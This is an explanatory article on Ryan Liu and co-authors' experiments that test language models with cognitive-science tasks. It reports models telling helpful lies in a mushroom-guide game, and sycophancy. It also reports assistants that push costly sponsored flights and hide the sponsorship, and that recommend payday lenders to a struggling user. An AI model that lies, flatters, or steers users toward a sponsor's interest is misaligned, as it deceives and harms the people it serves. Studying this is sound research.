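# Ryan Liu's research on language models using experiments from cognitive science

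## Why test a language model with experiments made for people

Ryan Liu, a PhD student in computer science at Princeton University, studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using experiments that psychologists designed for people. Many of these experiments come with a mathematical model of how people choose or speak. Liu and co-authors give the same tasks to language models and check how well the same mathematics describes their answers.

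Liu previously studied peer review at scientific conferences, working with the computer scientist Nihar Shah at Carnegie Mellon University, where Liu earned bachelor's and master's degrees. Liu's master's thesis tested for anchoring, reviewers' tendency to stay too close to their first score after the authors reply. Liu's adviser at Princeton is Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and computer science who directs the university's AI Lab.

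The main papers are joint work, and each has two or three first authors who contributed equally. Theodore Sumers, then at Princeton and later at the AI company Anthropic, was a first author of the earliest, *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), which gave models a game in which a true remark can be useless and a false one useful. Jiayi Geng, also a Princeton computer scientist, shared first authorship of two more. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions about gamblers with what the gamblers did, and *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason in writing. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University worked on both. The Princeton psychologist Tania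 Lombrozo worked on *Mind Your Step*, which took one of its tasks from her earlier experiments on explanation. Addison Wu, a Princeton undergraduate, shares first authorship of the two most recent papers. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models discount advice from people with a stake in the outcome, and *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the conflicts of interest that advertising creates.

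Liu described the common aim in the abstract of a Princeton examination talk, *From Overthinking to Simulation* (2025), as tying loosely defined terms such as "overthinking" and "helpfulness" to theories that are already developed. The theory for overthinking is the psychology of deliberation, and the theory for honesty and helpfulness is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation (be truthful, informative, relevant and clear). Liu also works on using models to simulate people, for instance as stand-ins for research subjects, and that work depends on models representing human behavior accurately.

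### What the experiments vary

A language model is a large neural network that predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights to improve these predictions. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

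A language model trained only to predict text continues it in the manner of its training data. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the second model. In the honesty study, Liu and colleagues say that RLHF trains a model towards what people value, whereas the earlier stage only trains it to imitate what people do. They could therefore test some models before and after RLHF to see whether it changed how the models trade one value against another.

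The experimenters also vary the prompt. In these papers, zero-shot prompting means asking for the answer with no examples and no written reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting means having the model write out its reasoning before answering. In the honesty study, a direct answer could be up to 20 tokens long and a chain-of-thought response up to 500, but the researchers scored only the final answer. The reasoning matters because the final answer depends on all the text before it, including text the model has just written.

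Developers now also train models to reason this way without being prompted to, which complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues had no non-reasoning version of o1-preview, an early OpenAI model of this type, so they used a different model, GPT-4o, as the baseline.

### The argument from opacity

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which lists Liu among its thirteen authors, makes the fullest case for this kind of research. It starts from the premise that computer scientists have built systems they do not understand. A trained network consists of a large number of unlabelled continuous weights. For many leading systems, the companies release neither the weights nor the training data, so outside researchers can study only how the systems behave.

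Cognitive scientists have had to infer how the mind works from behaviour since their field began. Ananthaswamy, in *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Griffiths on their 70 years of "trying to make sense of a complex system based just on its behavior". Applying their methods to a language model requires only that techniques for reasoning from behaviour to its causes should work on more than one kind of system, not that the model has a mind like a person's.

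Ku and colleagues organise those techniques with a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can study any information-processing system at three levels.

The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. For a language model, the original problem is next-token prediction. This suggests that a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant, such as counting letters. When the correct count was 30, GPT-4 got it right 97% of the time. When it was 29, a number that appears less often in writing, accuracy fell to 17%. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have replaced it, so we can't infer much about today's systems from these figures. But analyzing the training objective did predict a failure that few people would have thought to look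 for.

The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate the solution. Psychologists often study these through similarity judgments. When people rate how alike two musical notes are, their ratings fall as the notes move apart in pitch, then rise again when the notes are an octave apart. A statistical technique that turns such ratings into distances in space arranges the notes in a helix. Language models have never heard the notes, but their ratings also produce a helix.

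The implementation level is about how a system is physically built, from neurons in a brain or from artificial units and weights in a network. To study it, researchers need access to the system's internals. In activation patching, they replace the numbers passing through one part of a network and observe how the output changes. The technique helped researchers find "induction heads", components that let a model pick up and continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt.

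Liu's experiments mostly belong to the computational level, since they compare a model's choices with a formal account of what a rational or cooperative agent would do. Ku and colleagues argue that such an account is useful even for a system that falls short of it, because the shortfall shows researchers what they still have to explain at the lower levels. Working at the computational level also limits what researchers can conclude about a model's internal processes, because two quite different processes can produce the same pattern of choices. Ku and colleagues also distinguish competence from performance, as psychologists do, since a model may have the underlying ability but fail because of how the experimenter phrased the question.

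### What a controlled task adds to a benchmark

Most AI evaluation uses benchmarks, large sets of questions on which a model earns a percentage score. The score doesn't always show how the model got its answers. Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* gives an example from Griffiths. GPT-4 could decode ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, but failed at ROT12, which shifts each letter 12. People often use ROT13 online to hide spoilers, but they rarely use ROT12. A test with only ROT13 would have suggested that the model had a general decoding skill. Finding the difference requires testing both ciphers, which are identical except for one feature.

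Honesty and helpfulness raise a similar problem, because benchmarks tend to measure each separately. People who are asked the time often round to the nearest five minutes, which is slightly false but usually considerate, and give the exact time if the person asking is setting a watch. Liu and colleagues argue that conversation is full of these trade-offs, and that seeing how a model handles them requires a task in which the true answer and the useful answer differ.

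Indirect tasks can also reveal what direct questions miss. Psychologists have long known that participants give answers they think are acceptable, and RLHF trains chatbots to do something similar. In an example from Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 cautioned against stereotypes when asked whether women are poor managers. But when asked to pair words with the names Julia and Ben, it often paired "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "management" and "salary" with Ben.

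The formal models are the part of the toolkit that benchmarks lack altogether. Several of the ones Liu and co-authors use rest on a rule for noisy choice:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × utility of the option)

People choose an option more often the better it is for them, and β sets how strongly their choices depend on that utility. Suppose a speaker is choosing between two remarks with utilities of 1 and 0. With β at 0, the speaker picks at random; with β at 1, they pick the better remark about 73% of the time, and with β at 3, about 95%. Utility can be a weighted sum of things the speaker cares about. In the honesty study, one trade-off weight, λ, runs from 0 for a speaker who cares only about truth to 1 for one who cares only about helping.

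To fit the rule, the researchers start with the answers and search for the values of β and λ that would make those answers most probable. The fitted values have a meaning, and the researchers can compare them across models, prompts and people. But that meaning depends on whether the rule fairly describes how the answers arise, and the fitting procedure produces values even if it doesn't.

Researchers elsewhere have extended the idea. In the Harvard-led study *Inside you are many wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of polite speech to language models' answers and followed the fitted weights through the stages of training.

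### How a study runs

Liu and colleagues begin with a human experiment that already has data and, in most cases, a formal model. For the study of gambles, they started with 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles answered by at least 15 people, and kept the 9,831 that showed every probability and gave participants feedback. For the honesty study, they used a game that Sumers had already run with people.

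Then they adapt the task, often by doing little more than putting the instructions into a prompt. But some features of a human experiment have no effect on a model. One of the tasks in the motives study originally gave people two seconds to compare the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture, so that they would be unsure of their count and open to advice. Because a time limit does not make a language model unsure, Wu and colleagues added visual noise to the pictures instead. They checked that this worked, and found that the models' first guesses were right 18 to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people in the original. The substitution is sensible, but it means that people and models were uncertain for different reasons.

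Language models can favour whichever option appears first, or prefer one colour to another for reasons unrelated to the task. In the honesty study, the researchers therefore randomised which features carried which values, the order of the features, and whether the values ran upwards or downwards. In the study of gambles, they shuffled the two options.

The researchers also ask the same question many times. The honesty study collected 30 responses for each situation. In the study of gambles, most of the models that answered without chain-of-thought reasoning gave as many responses to each problem as there had been human participants. When the models did use chain-of-thought, the researchers checked 1,000 problems and found that the models made the same choice every time, so they collected only one answer per problem.

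Repeated sampling of this kind measures how much a single model's answers vary, so it is closer to questioning one person thirty times than to questioning thirty people. Andrew Nam, a Princeton researcher whom Ananthaswamy interviewed, proposes training about thirty copies of a model from different random starting points and testing them all, which would give something more like a human sample, though outsiders cannot do this with a commercial system.

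After fitting the formal model, the researchers compare the language model with people and with the rational answer, and the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the choice is between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value (the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability), at $5, but many people would take the $4. A language model that always picks the gamble is rational by this standard but predicts people's choices poorly. In the motives study, the rational answer is less obvious, so Wu and colleagues calculate it from a model of how much a careful listener should trust a speaker who stands to gain.

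The study of written reasoning follows the procedure only in part. Liu and colleagues compared models' performance with and without chain-of-thought, and checked whether it changed in the same direction as people's performance does when they deliberate. This is a looser kind of match than a fitted choice rule would give, and they did not fit one in this study.

Readers of this work disagree about how much such comparisons can support, starting with λ. It measures honesty in the sense of Grice's maxim of Quality, applied to facts the prompt has just supplied. Someone who thinks of honesty as a lasting disposition that includes volunteering unwelcome news may doubt that a weight from a game reveals much about it. Murthy and colleagues, however, consider fitted weights of this general kind a promising way to see what training does to a model's values.

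The models expected the gamblers to be more rational than the gamblers really were. A reader could call this a misjudgment or a similarity to humans, because people tend to expect the same of one another.

The last dispute is about when a result about people should carry over to a model. Liu and colleagues expect written reasoning to hurt a model on tasks where deliberation hurts people, if the constraint that causes the harm in people also applies to the model. The second condition is harder to establish because it requires knowing why people fail at a task and whether a language model has the same weakness.

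## Do language models put helpfulness above honesty?

To test whether a model favours honesty or helpfulness, Liu and colleagues needed definitions under which a remark could be one without the other. They based honesty on Grice's maxim of Quality, which requires speakers to believe what they say and have evidence for it, and helpfulness on his maxim of Relation, which requires speakers to be relevant. Grice wrote little about what makes a remark relevant, so the researchers adopted a later interpretation in which a remark is relevant if it improves the decision the listener is about to make.

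A Rational Speech Acts model, in which a speaker chooses words by working out how a listener will interpret them, uses both definitions.

### A guide, a tourist and three mushrooms

The task is a game called a signaling bandit. (In this field, a "bandit" is a choice among options whose payoffs the player has to learn.) Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues introduced it in computer simulations in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), and Sumers, Ho and colleagues ran it with people in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (2023). The speaker is a guide in a forest of edible mushrooms. Each colour and each pattern has a score, and a mushroom's tastiness is the sum of its two scores. A tourist who knows none of the scores must pick one of three mushrooms, but the guide may first state the score of one colour or pattern.

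A true message earns the guide 1 point for honesty and a false one loses 1 point. Helpfulness is the real value of the mushroom the tourist can expect to end up with, assuming the tourist believes the message. The guide's total is

U = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

Suppose red is worth 0, blue −2, spots +1, solid 0 and stripes −1. The patch has a red spotted mushroom (+1), a red solid one (0) and a blue striped one (−3). The tourist assumes any feature the guide doesn't mention is worth 0, and chooses by the noisy rule with β set to 1.

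| Message | True? | Picks red spotted | Picks red solid | Picks blue striped | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red is 0" | Yes | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.67 |
| "Spots are +1" | Yes | 58% | 21% | 21% | −0.06 |
| "Blue is −2" | Yes | 47% | 47% | 6% | +0.28 |
| "Spots are +2" | No | 79% | 11% | 11% | +0.47 |

If a guide can say only "Spots are +1", which is true, or "Spots are +2", which is false, the true message scores (1 − λ) − 0.06λ and the false one scores 0.47λ − (1 − λ). These are equal when λ is about 0.79, so the guide prefers the lie only if helpfulness counts nearly four times as much as honesty. A guide who considers more messages can often find one that is both true and useful. If "Blue is −2" is also available, for example, the guide prefers the lie only when λ exceeds about 0.91.

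Lying may also hurt the tourist later if they carry the false belief to the next patch, which the example leaves out. In their 2021 simulations, Sumers and colleagues compared a speaker designed only to give the listener true beliefs with one designed only to improve the listener's current choice. The second speaker told the truth just 36% of the time and earned the listener 1.28 on the current patch, against 0.54 for the truthful speaker. But averaged over every patch the listener might meet, the second speaker's messages were worth 0.52, slightly less than the truthful speaker's. When the simulated speaker planned for a wider range of patches, it became more truthful. So a guide who cares about the tourist's future has a reason to be honest even without valuing truth for its own sake. In the 2024 study, helpfulness covers only the current patch.

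Sumers and colleagues found that when truth and usefulness conflicted in the game, people made a graded trade-off between them rather than putting either one first.

### What the 2024 models did

Liu and colleagues tested seven models, all since replaced by much stronger ones. In the first experiment, a model could send any of 30 messages, each pairing one of six features with one of five values.

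RLHF, which trains models towards human preferences, improved both truthfulness and helpfulness, at least in the two models tested before and after it. When the models answered directly, LLaMA 2's share of true messages rose from 41% to 59% and its share of helpful ones from 51% to 74%. Mixtral's true messages rose from 63% to 91% and its helpful ones from 61% to 72%.

LLaMA 2's λ nevertheless rose from .56 to .68, meaning that it gave more weight to helpfulness relative to honesty. Its β doubled over the same step, from 1 to 2, so the trained model chose less randomly and could be more truthful despite the higher λ. A lower λ also doesn't guarantee a better speaker. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a λ of .15 and GPT-4 had one of .35, yet GPT-4 was at least as truthful (100% against 98%) and much more helpful (90% against 66%).

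Chain-of-thought prompting shifted some models away from honesty and toward helpfulness. The evidence for a rise in λ was overwhelming in four of the seven models. λ rose from .68 to .90 in LLaMA 2 Chat, the RLHF version, and from .50 to .85 in Mixtral Instruct. Mixtral Instruct's true messages fell from 91% to 57%, and the share of its lies that were helpful rose from 48% to 81%. λ barely changed in GPT-4 (.35 to .32) and GPT-4 Turbo (.32 to .35). Both told the truth every time, with or without chain-of-thought prompting, and were helpful in about nine cases out of ten.

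Liu and colleagues noticed that the reasoning of the LLaMA and Mixtral models focused on getting the tourist to the best mushroom, and they suggest that this led the models to neglect honesty. In one of their examples, Mixtral Instruct correctly identified a green spotted mushroom as the best in the patch, then told the tourist that green was worth +1, when it was worth −1. Spots were worth +2 and no other mushroom in the patch had them, so truthfully stating the value of spots would have been more persuasive. A high λ may therefore partly reflect poor planning, in which a model settles on a goal without searching for an honest way to reach it.

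In the second experiment, the researchers offered the model one message and asked whether it would say it or stay silent. They chose messages that were false but useful, or true but harmful to the tourist's choice. Before RLHF, Mixtral seems to have responded with little regard for either truth or helpfulness. The messages it agreed to say were 30% true and 60% helpful, and the full set was 31% true and 59% helpful, as we can tell from LLaMA 2, which agreed to say every message when answering directly. The fitting procedure still gave Mixtral a λ of 1.00, which would suggest that it considered only helpfulness and ignored truth, so that value is somewhat suspect.

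GPT-4 Turbo's results are easier to interpret. With chain-of-thought and a neutral prompt, its λ was .06, and 94% of what it agreed to say was true. In one case, it declined to say something false that would have steered tourists away from the worst mushroom, on the grounds that "a wrong fact could mislead the tourists in different circumstances". The 2021 simulations measured this harm from lying.

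The researchers then told the model that its job was to guide tourists to tasty mushrooms and added, "You are allowed to lie." With chain-of-thought, GPT-4 Turbo's λ rose to .75 and its true statements fell to 44%. Without chain-of-thought, the same instruction left λ at .15. The smaller models didn't adjust sensibly to such prompts. People given no special instruction behaved most like GPT-4 Turbo when it was allowed to lie, so by default this model was more truthful than the human players.

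For the third experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the structure but replaced the guide with an estate agent or a restaurant server, and tested only the three GPT models. These realistic settings favoured honesty, and without chain-of-thought, λ never rose above .07 under any prompt. But with chain-of-thought and permission to lie, GPT-4 Turbo went back up to .75 in both settings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three, reached .61 in the restaurant with chain-of-thought but no encouragement.

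### Tests by other groups

An independent study reports different results on reasoning. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (previously titled *Inside you are many wolves*), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models a social problem. Someone has baked a cake and asks a knowledgeable friend how it was. The friend thinks it deserves, for example, one star out of five. The model picks the friend's reply from eight options, four descriptive words and their negations.

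In the formal model behind this task, which has more parts than Liu's, the speaker weighs being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. The number φ describes the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. Language models with a small reasoning budget had a φ about 0.23 higher than those with none. Reasoning therefore shifted these models towards being informative, although it made several models less truthful in the mushroom game.

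The two results can both be right, because honesty competes with getting the tourist a better mushroom in the mushroom game and with sparing someone's feelings in the cake task. If reasoning moves a model towards whatever it takes the task to be, it could shift the model towards honesty or away from it. Murthy and colleagues found some support for this when they prompted models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. The models then gave a lot of weight to seeming kind but little to informing the listener or actually cheering them up, a pattern the researchers associate with sycophancy. The sharpest change came between no reasoning and a small amount of it. Prompts of this kind also shifted models much further than the equivalent instructions shifted people.

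They also followed eight training runs, combining two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model mattered more than the feedback. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2024 RLHF result, which is based on two pairs of models.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi, 2026) used a classic economic model in which an adviser knows a number and benefits if the listener acts as if it were somewhat higher. In theory, such an adviser should give only a range that contains the number. The language models instead gave precise answers with a steady exaggeration in their own favour, and they exaggerated more when their payoff was more biased. Telling them to be honest rather than to maximise their payoff made almost no difference. GPT-4 Turbo did respond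 to prompting in the mushroom game, but there the lie serves the listener rather than the adviser.

### When the chatbot has a sponsor

In the mushroom game, the guide only has to help the tourist, but a commercial chatbot may have to help an advertiser as well as the user. In the April 2026 advertising study, Wu and colleagues drew on Grice's maxims and US advertising rules to describe seven ways a sponsor's interests can conflict with a user's, and they designed tests based on these conflicts.

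In the main test, the model is an assistant on a flight-booking site. A customer wants to fly to Mumbai, and the model must recommend either a sponsored flight priced between 1,200 and 1,500 or an ordinary one priced between 500 and 699. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, averaged over richer and poorer customers and over answers with and without reasoning. On the same average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28% of the time. When Claude 4.5 Opus reasoned first, it never recommended the sponsored flight.

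Models recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off, such as a neurosurgeon or a technology executive, than to a warehouse worker or a single parent. Reasoning widened the gap, raising the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points and lowering it for poorer ones by 9, although the second change was within the margin of error. Wealth may not be the whole explanation, because the prompts also gave the two groups different reasons to travel. The well-off customers were going to a concert or visiting friends, while the poorer ones had a family emergency or trouble with a landlord. A model that recommended the expensive flight less often to people in a crisis, regardless of their wealth, would produce similar results.

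In a second test, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. GPT-5.1 with reasoning brought up the sponsored alternative about 94% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stops from any model. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they omitted that it was sponsored in 65% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which did well in the first test, omitted this at least 95% of the time.

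One objection is that the models were just obeying the company that deployed them. Wu and colleagues answer that the prompt suggested favouring sponsors but did not require it. I doubt this will convince many people who read the prompts for the flight tests.

One version asks the model to "try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners", which most employees would take as an instruction. The fitted weights also suggest that models were following a request to favour sponsors rather than weighing the company's profit. Wu and colleagues varied the company's commission and the customer's funds, and models responded less consistently to the commission than to the ticket's cost relative to those funds. A model weighing the company's profit should respond to the commission. However, some models recommended the sponsored flight almost every time, which left little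 room for their choices to change. A single trade-off weight like λ also fitted these choices poorly, and for some models it fell outside the range from 0 to 1, so the researchers gave the customer and the company separate weights.

Obedience explains the other results less well. When the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the prompt told the model to promote two payday lenders, which charge high rates to people who often can't repay, if it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model could have followed that prompt without mentioning the lenders. Nine of the ten models recommended them more than 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1% of the time.

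### True statements that mislead

The flight assistants that did not mention sponsorship would have passed the 2024 study's honesty test, since everything they said was true, but many people would still call them dishonest. The 2024 study includes a similar case. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as an estate agent and prompted to state only facts, agreed to tell a buyer that colonial houses were worth +1. This was correct, but the only colonial house on offer was in the worst location and was the worst of the three houses. By the study's definitions, the agent was honest and unhelpful, though a buyer who ended up in that house might call the agent dishonest.

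Liu and colleagues accept that honesty in people covers more than literal truth, including giving a balanced picture over time. Their narrower definition lets the experiment put honesty and helpfulness in conflict. If misleading someone with a true statement counted as dishonest, honesty would depend on the listener's decision, just as helpfulness does. The advertising study accounts for misleading true statements by using more of Grice's maxims. Hiding a price breaks the maxims of Quantity and Manner even when every word is true, so Wu and colleagues could count omissions separately from lies.

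The scoring is also all or nothing. If spots are worth +1, the guide loses one point for saying either "Spots are +2" or "Spots are −2", although the first is a mild exaggeration and the second has the wrong sign. People who round the time would also lose a point. The cake study's measure of informativeness is graded, since it depends on how likely the listener is to infer the speaker's real opinion.

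The game also leaves out the half of Quality that requires adequate evidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF undermines this requirement by rewarding fluent and satisfying answers whether or not the model has grounds for them. The mushroom game can't test that claim, because the prompt gives the guide every score. A model that never lies in the game might still invent an answer when it doesn't know one.

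## Do language models expect people to be more rational than they are?

A lottery ticket with a 5% chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $5. Someone who went by expected value would swap it for $6 in cash, but many people would keep the ticket. The same people might take $45 over an even chance of $100, which has an expected value of $50. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1979 that people tend to seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely, and that they tend to do the opposite with losses.

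An assistant that gives financial advice would need to anticipate choices like these. In cognitive science, forward modelling means predicting a choice from someone's preferences, and inverse modelling means inferring someone's preferences from a choice. In the study of gambles, Liu and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on both.

### Predicting which gamble people choose

The 9,831 problems in the forward test came from the choices13k dataset. In each problem, the models predicted which of two gambling machines a person would choose, given the payoffs and probabilities of each. The table shows how closely their predictions, made after chain-of-thought reasoning, correlated with the expected-value rule and with what people chose. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

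| Model | Correlation with expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

All five models predicted that people would follow the rule more closely than they actually did. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it.

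When models answered directly, without written reasoning, their answers correlated much less with the rule (0.18 to 0.41). The researchers fitted 18 psychological theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers. The best fit suggested that the model usually expected people to treat probabilities accurately, but sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. With chain-of-thought, its predictions' correlation with the rule fell to 0.87, and their correlation with human choices rose to 0.63. The correlation with human choices was 0.53 to 0.55 when the prompt described a man or woman of a particular age. GPT-4o could therefore predict less rational choices, but it did not do so when asked about people.

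The prompt may have encouraged this. It told the model that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to a statement of the rule. It also said the person would get 10% of the result as a bonus, and no bonus if the result was negative. Someone who can't lose money has good reason to take a gamble with a large possible loss, even when its expected value is poor with losses counted. Some of the choices that broke the rule may therefore have been sensible.

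Another possible problem is that the human data take a different form from the answers they are compared with. The expected-value rule always picks one gamble, and so did the models after chain-of-thought, because they gave the same answer every time. The human data are proportions, such as 70% choosing one machine. Such proportions can't correlate perfectly with an all-or-nothing rule, even if the majority always follows it. In that case, if the proportions were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the correlation would be about 0.87.

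This probably explains little of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48, because the researchers seem to have reduced the human data to majority choices before comparing them with the rule. The mean squared errors, which are the average squared differences between two sets of answers, support this. GPT-4o disagreed with the rule on less than 3% of problems, so its error against the human proportions can differ from the rule's by at most 0.03. GPT-4o's error was 0.164, so the 0.258 reported for people against the rule is too large to have been calculated from proportions. It fits majority choices that broke the rule on 25.8% of problems. If so, GPT-4o predicted the gamble with the higher expected value about 97% of the time, and the majority of people chose it about 74% of the time.

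The form of the answers matters more for how well the models predicted people's choices. When GPT-4o estimated what percentage of people would choose each machine, its squared error fell by about a fifth, from 0.164 to 0.128. But its correlation with people's choices did not improve (0.58 against 0.61), so hedging made its mistakes smaller without making it better at telling which gambles people like. Its correlation with the rule was still 0.85.

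Liu and colleagues had no data on how people would predict one another's choices in these gambles. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others' choices to be closer to expected value than their own. The models may be making the same mistake. But the people in that study still expected others to avoid or seek risk to some extent, while GPT-4o expected almost none of this after reasoning, so it may be exaggerating the human mistake.

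### Inferring what people like

For the inverse test, the researchers adapted a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp. Participants saw 47 choices between bags of sweets and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked a particular sweet, X.

Bayes' rule gives a rational way to do this. An observer starts with a probability for each set of tastes the person might have, then works out how likely someone with each set would be to make the observed choice. The observer then raises the probability of tastes that make the choice more likely and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose each sweet is worth either 0 or 2 to the person, with equal probability, and the person chooses by the noisy rule with β set to 1.

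| Bag chosen | Bag rejected | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | None available | 50% |
| X and A | B | 62% |
| X | A | 69% |
| X | A and B | 73% |

Choosing X over A and B together is the strongest evidence of a preference for X, because the person gave up two sweets to get it. If there is no other bag, choosing X is no evidence of a preference.

The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers built a ranking from the results. When GPT-4o used chain-of-thought, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the Bayesian models. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87, still higher than its correlation with the better Bayesian model (0.74).

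Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's assumption that others act rationally. This could explain why simulated people often seem realistic to human readers even when they don't behave like real people.

However, the two tests involve different kinds of rationality. In the sweets task, a rational person only has to tend towards the bag they like more, while in the gambling task they have to multiply payoffs by probabilities and be indifferent to risk. Someone can reasonably expect other people to choose sweets they like without expecting them to calculate expected values. The sweets task also compares GPT-4o's inferences with people's inferences, not with anyone's real tastes, so it can't show that either set of inferences is wrong.

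### Do other studies find the same pattern?

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 16 classic questions that reveal human biases. They asked the models for their own answers, not for predictions about people. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, larger and newer models tended to be more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten. But on the six questions about preferences, larger and newer models were more human-like. Claude 3 Opus answered four of these as most people do, while the older Claude 2 did so on one.

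In one preference question, someone who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Then someone who has just received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same, but most people take the certain $500 in the first case and gamble in the second.

Choices between gambles are also a matter of preference, so these results seem to conflict with GPT-4o's close match to expected value. GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value even when Liu and colleagues had it choose for itself, so asking for a model's own choice does not explain the difference. However, their prompts stated the goal of maximising dollars and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Bini and colleagues also used a looser standard of rationality, expected utility, which allows people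 to dislike risk as long as they are consistent, so taking $45 over an even chance of $100 can be rational.

In strategic games, players have to judge how well their opponents reason. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is a half and the others guess at random, the average should be about 50 and the best guess about 25. If the others also work this out and guess 25, the best guess is about 12.5, and further steps of reasoning lead towards 0.

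When the fraction was a half, students in the original experiment averaged 27, and the models' averages ranged from 2 to 20. When it was two-thirds, the students averaged 37, and the models' averages ranged from 3 to 22. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than people do.

A model can guess low without overrating its opponents. Against students who average 27, the winning number is about 13.5, half their average. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.7, which is nearly ideal, and GPT-4o averaged 20.4, which is too high. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.0, so it clearly overrated the students. When the fraction is two-thirds, the winning number is about 24.5. All five models guessed below that, although the two GPT models came within three points.

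The prompt also described each model as having the same skills as its opponents, so it is hard to separate a model's view of the students from its own way of playing. The smallest Llama models guessed at least as high as people did. Alekseenko and colleagues also point to a game about requesting money in which models seemed less sophisticated than people.

People may adjust to language models as well. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that strong strategic reasoners were more likely than others to change their play when facing language models.

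### Can models stand in for people?

Liu and colleagues argue that "alignment" can mean matching either how people expect others to behave or how people actually behave. A model built to meet expectations should drop human habits such as accepting lower quality to save effort, while a model built to simulate people should keep them. They propose training a separate model for each purpose. They also suggest, but did not test, that training on human-written answers may favour realistic behaviour, and that RLHF may favour expected behaviour because raters reward what they expect from a model.

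Liu and colleagues call current models "fundamentally misaligned" for simulating human choices, and warn that policies based on simulated choices could go wrong in the same way as policies designed for perfectly rational people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic, arguing that simulation can work if researchers overcome five problems. The first is that models give answers that are too uniform. In the money-request game, for instance, they almost always asked for 19 or 20 points, while people's requests varied widely around a median of 17. Models also misrepresent particular groups and give answers skewed toward pleasing the user. They may also reach human-like answers in ways that people don't, and fail in situations that existing research does not cover.

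Their strongest evidence comes from a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. It scored 91% on a measure adjusted for sampling error, while members of the public scored 84%. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a model. The model matched each person's survey answers 85% as well as that person did when retaking the survey two weeks later.

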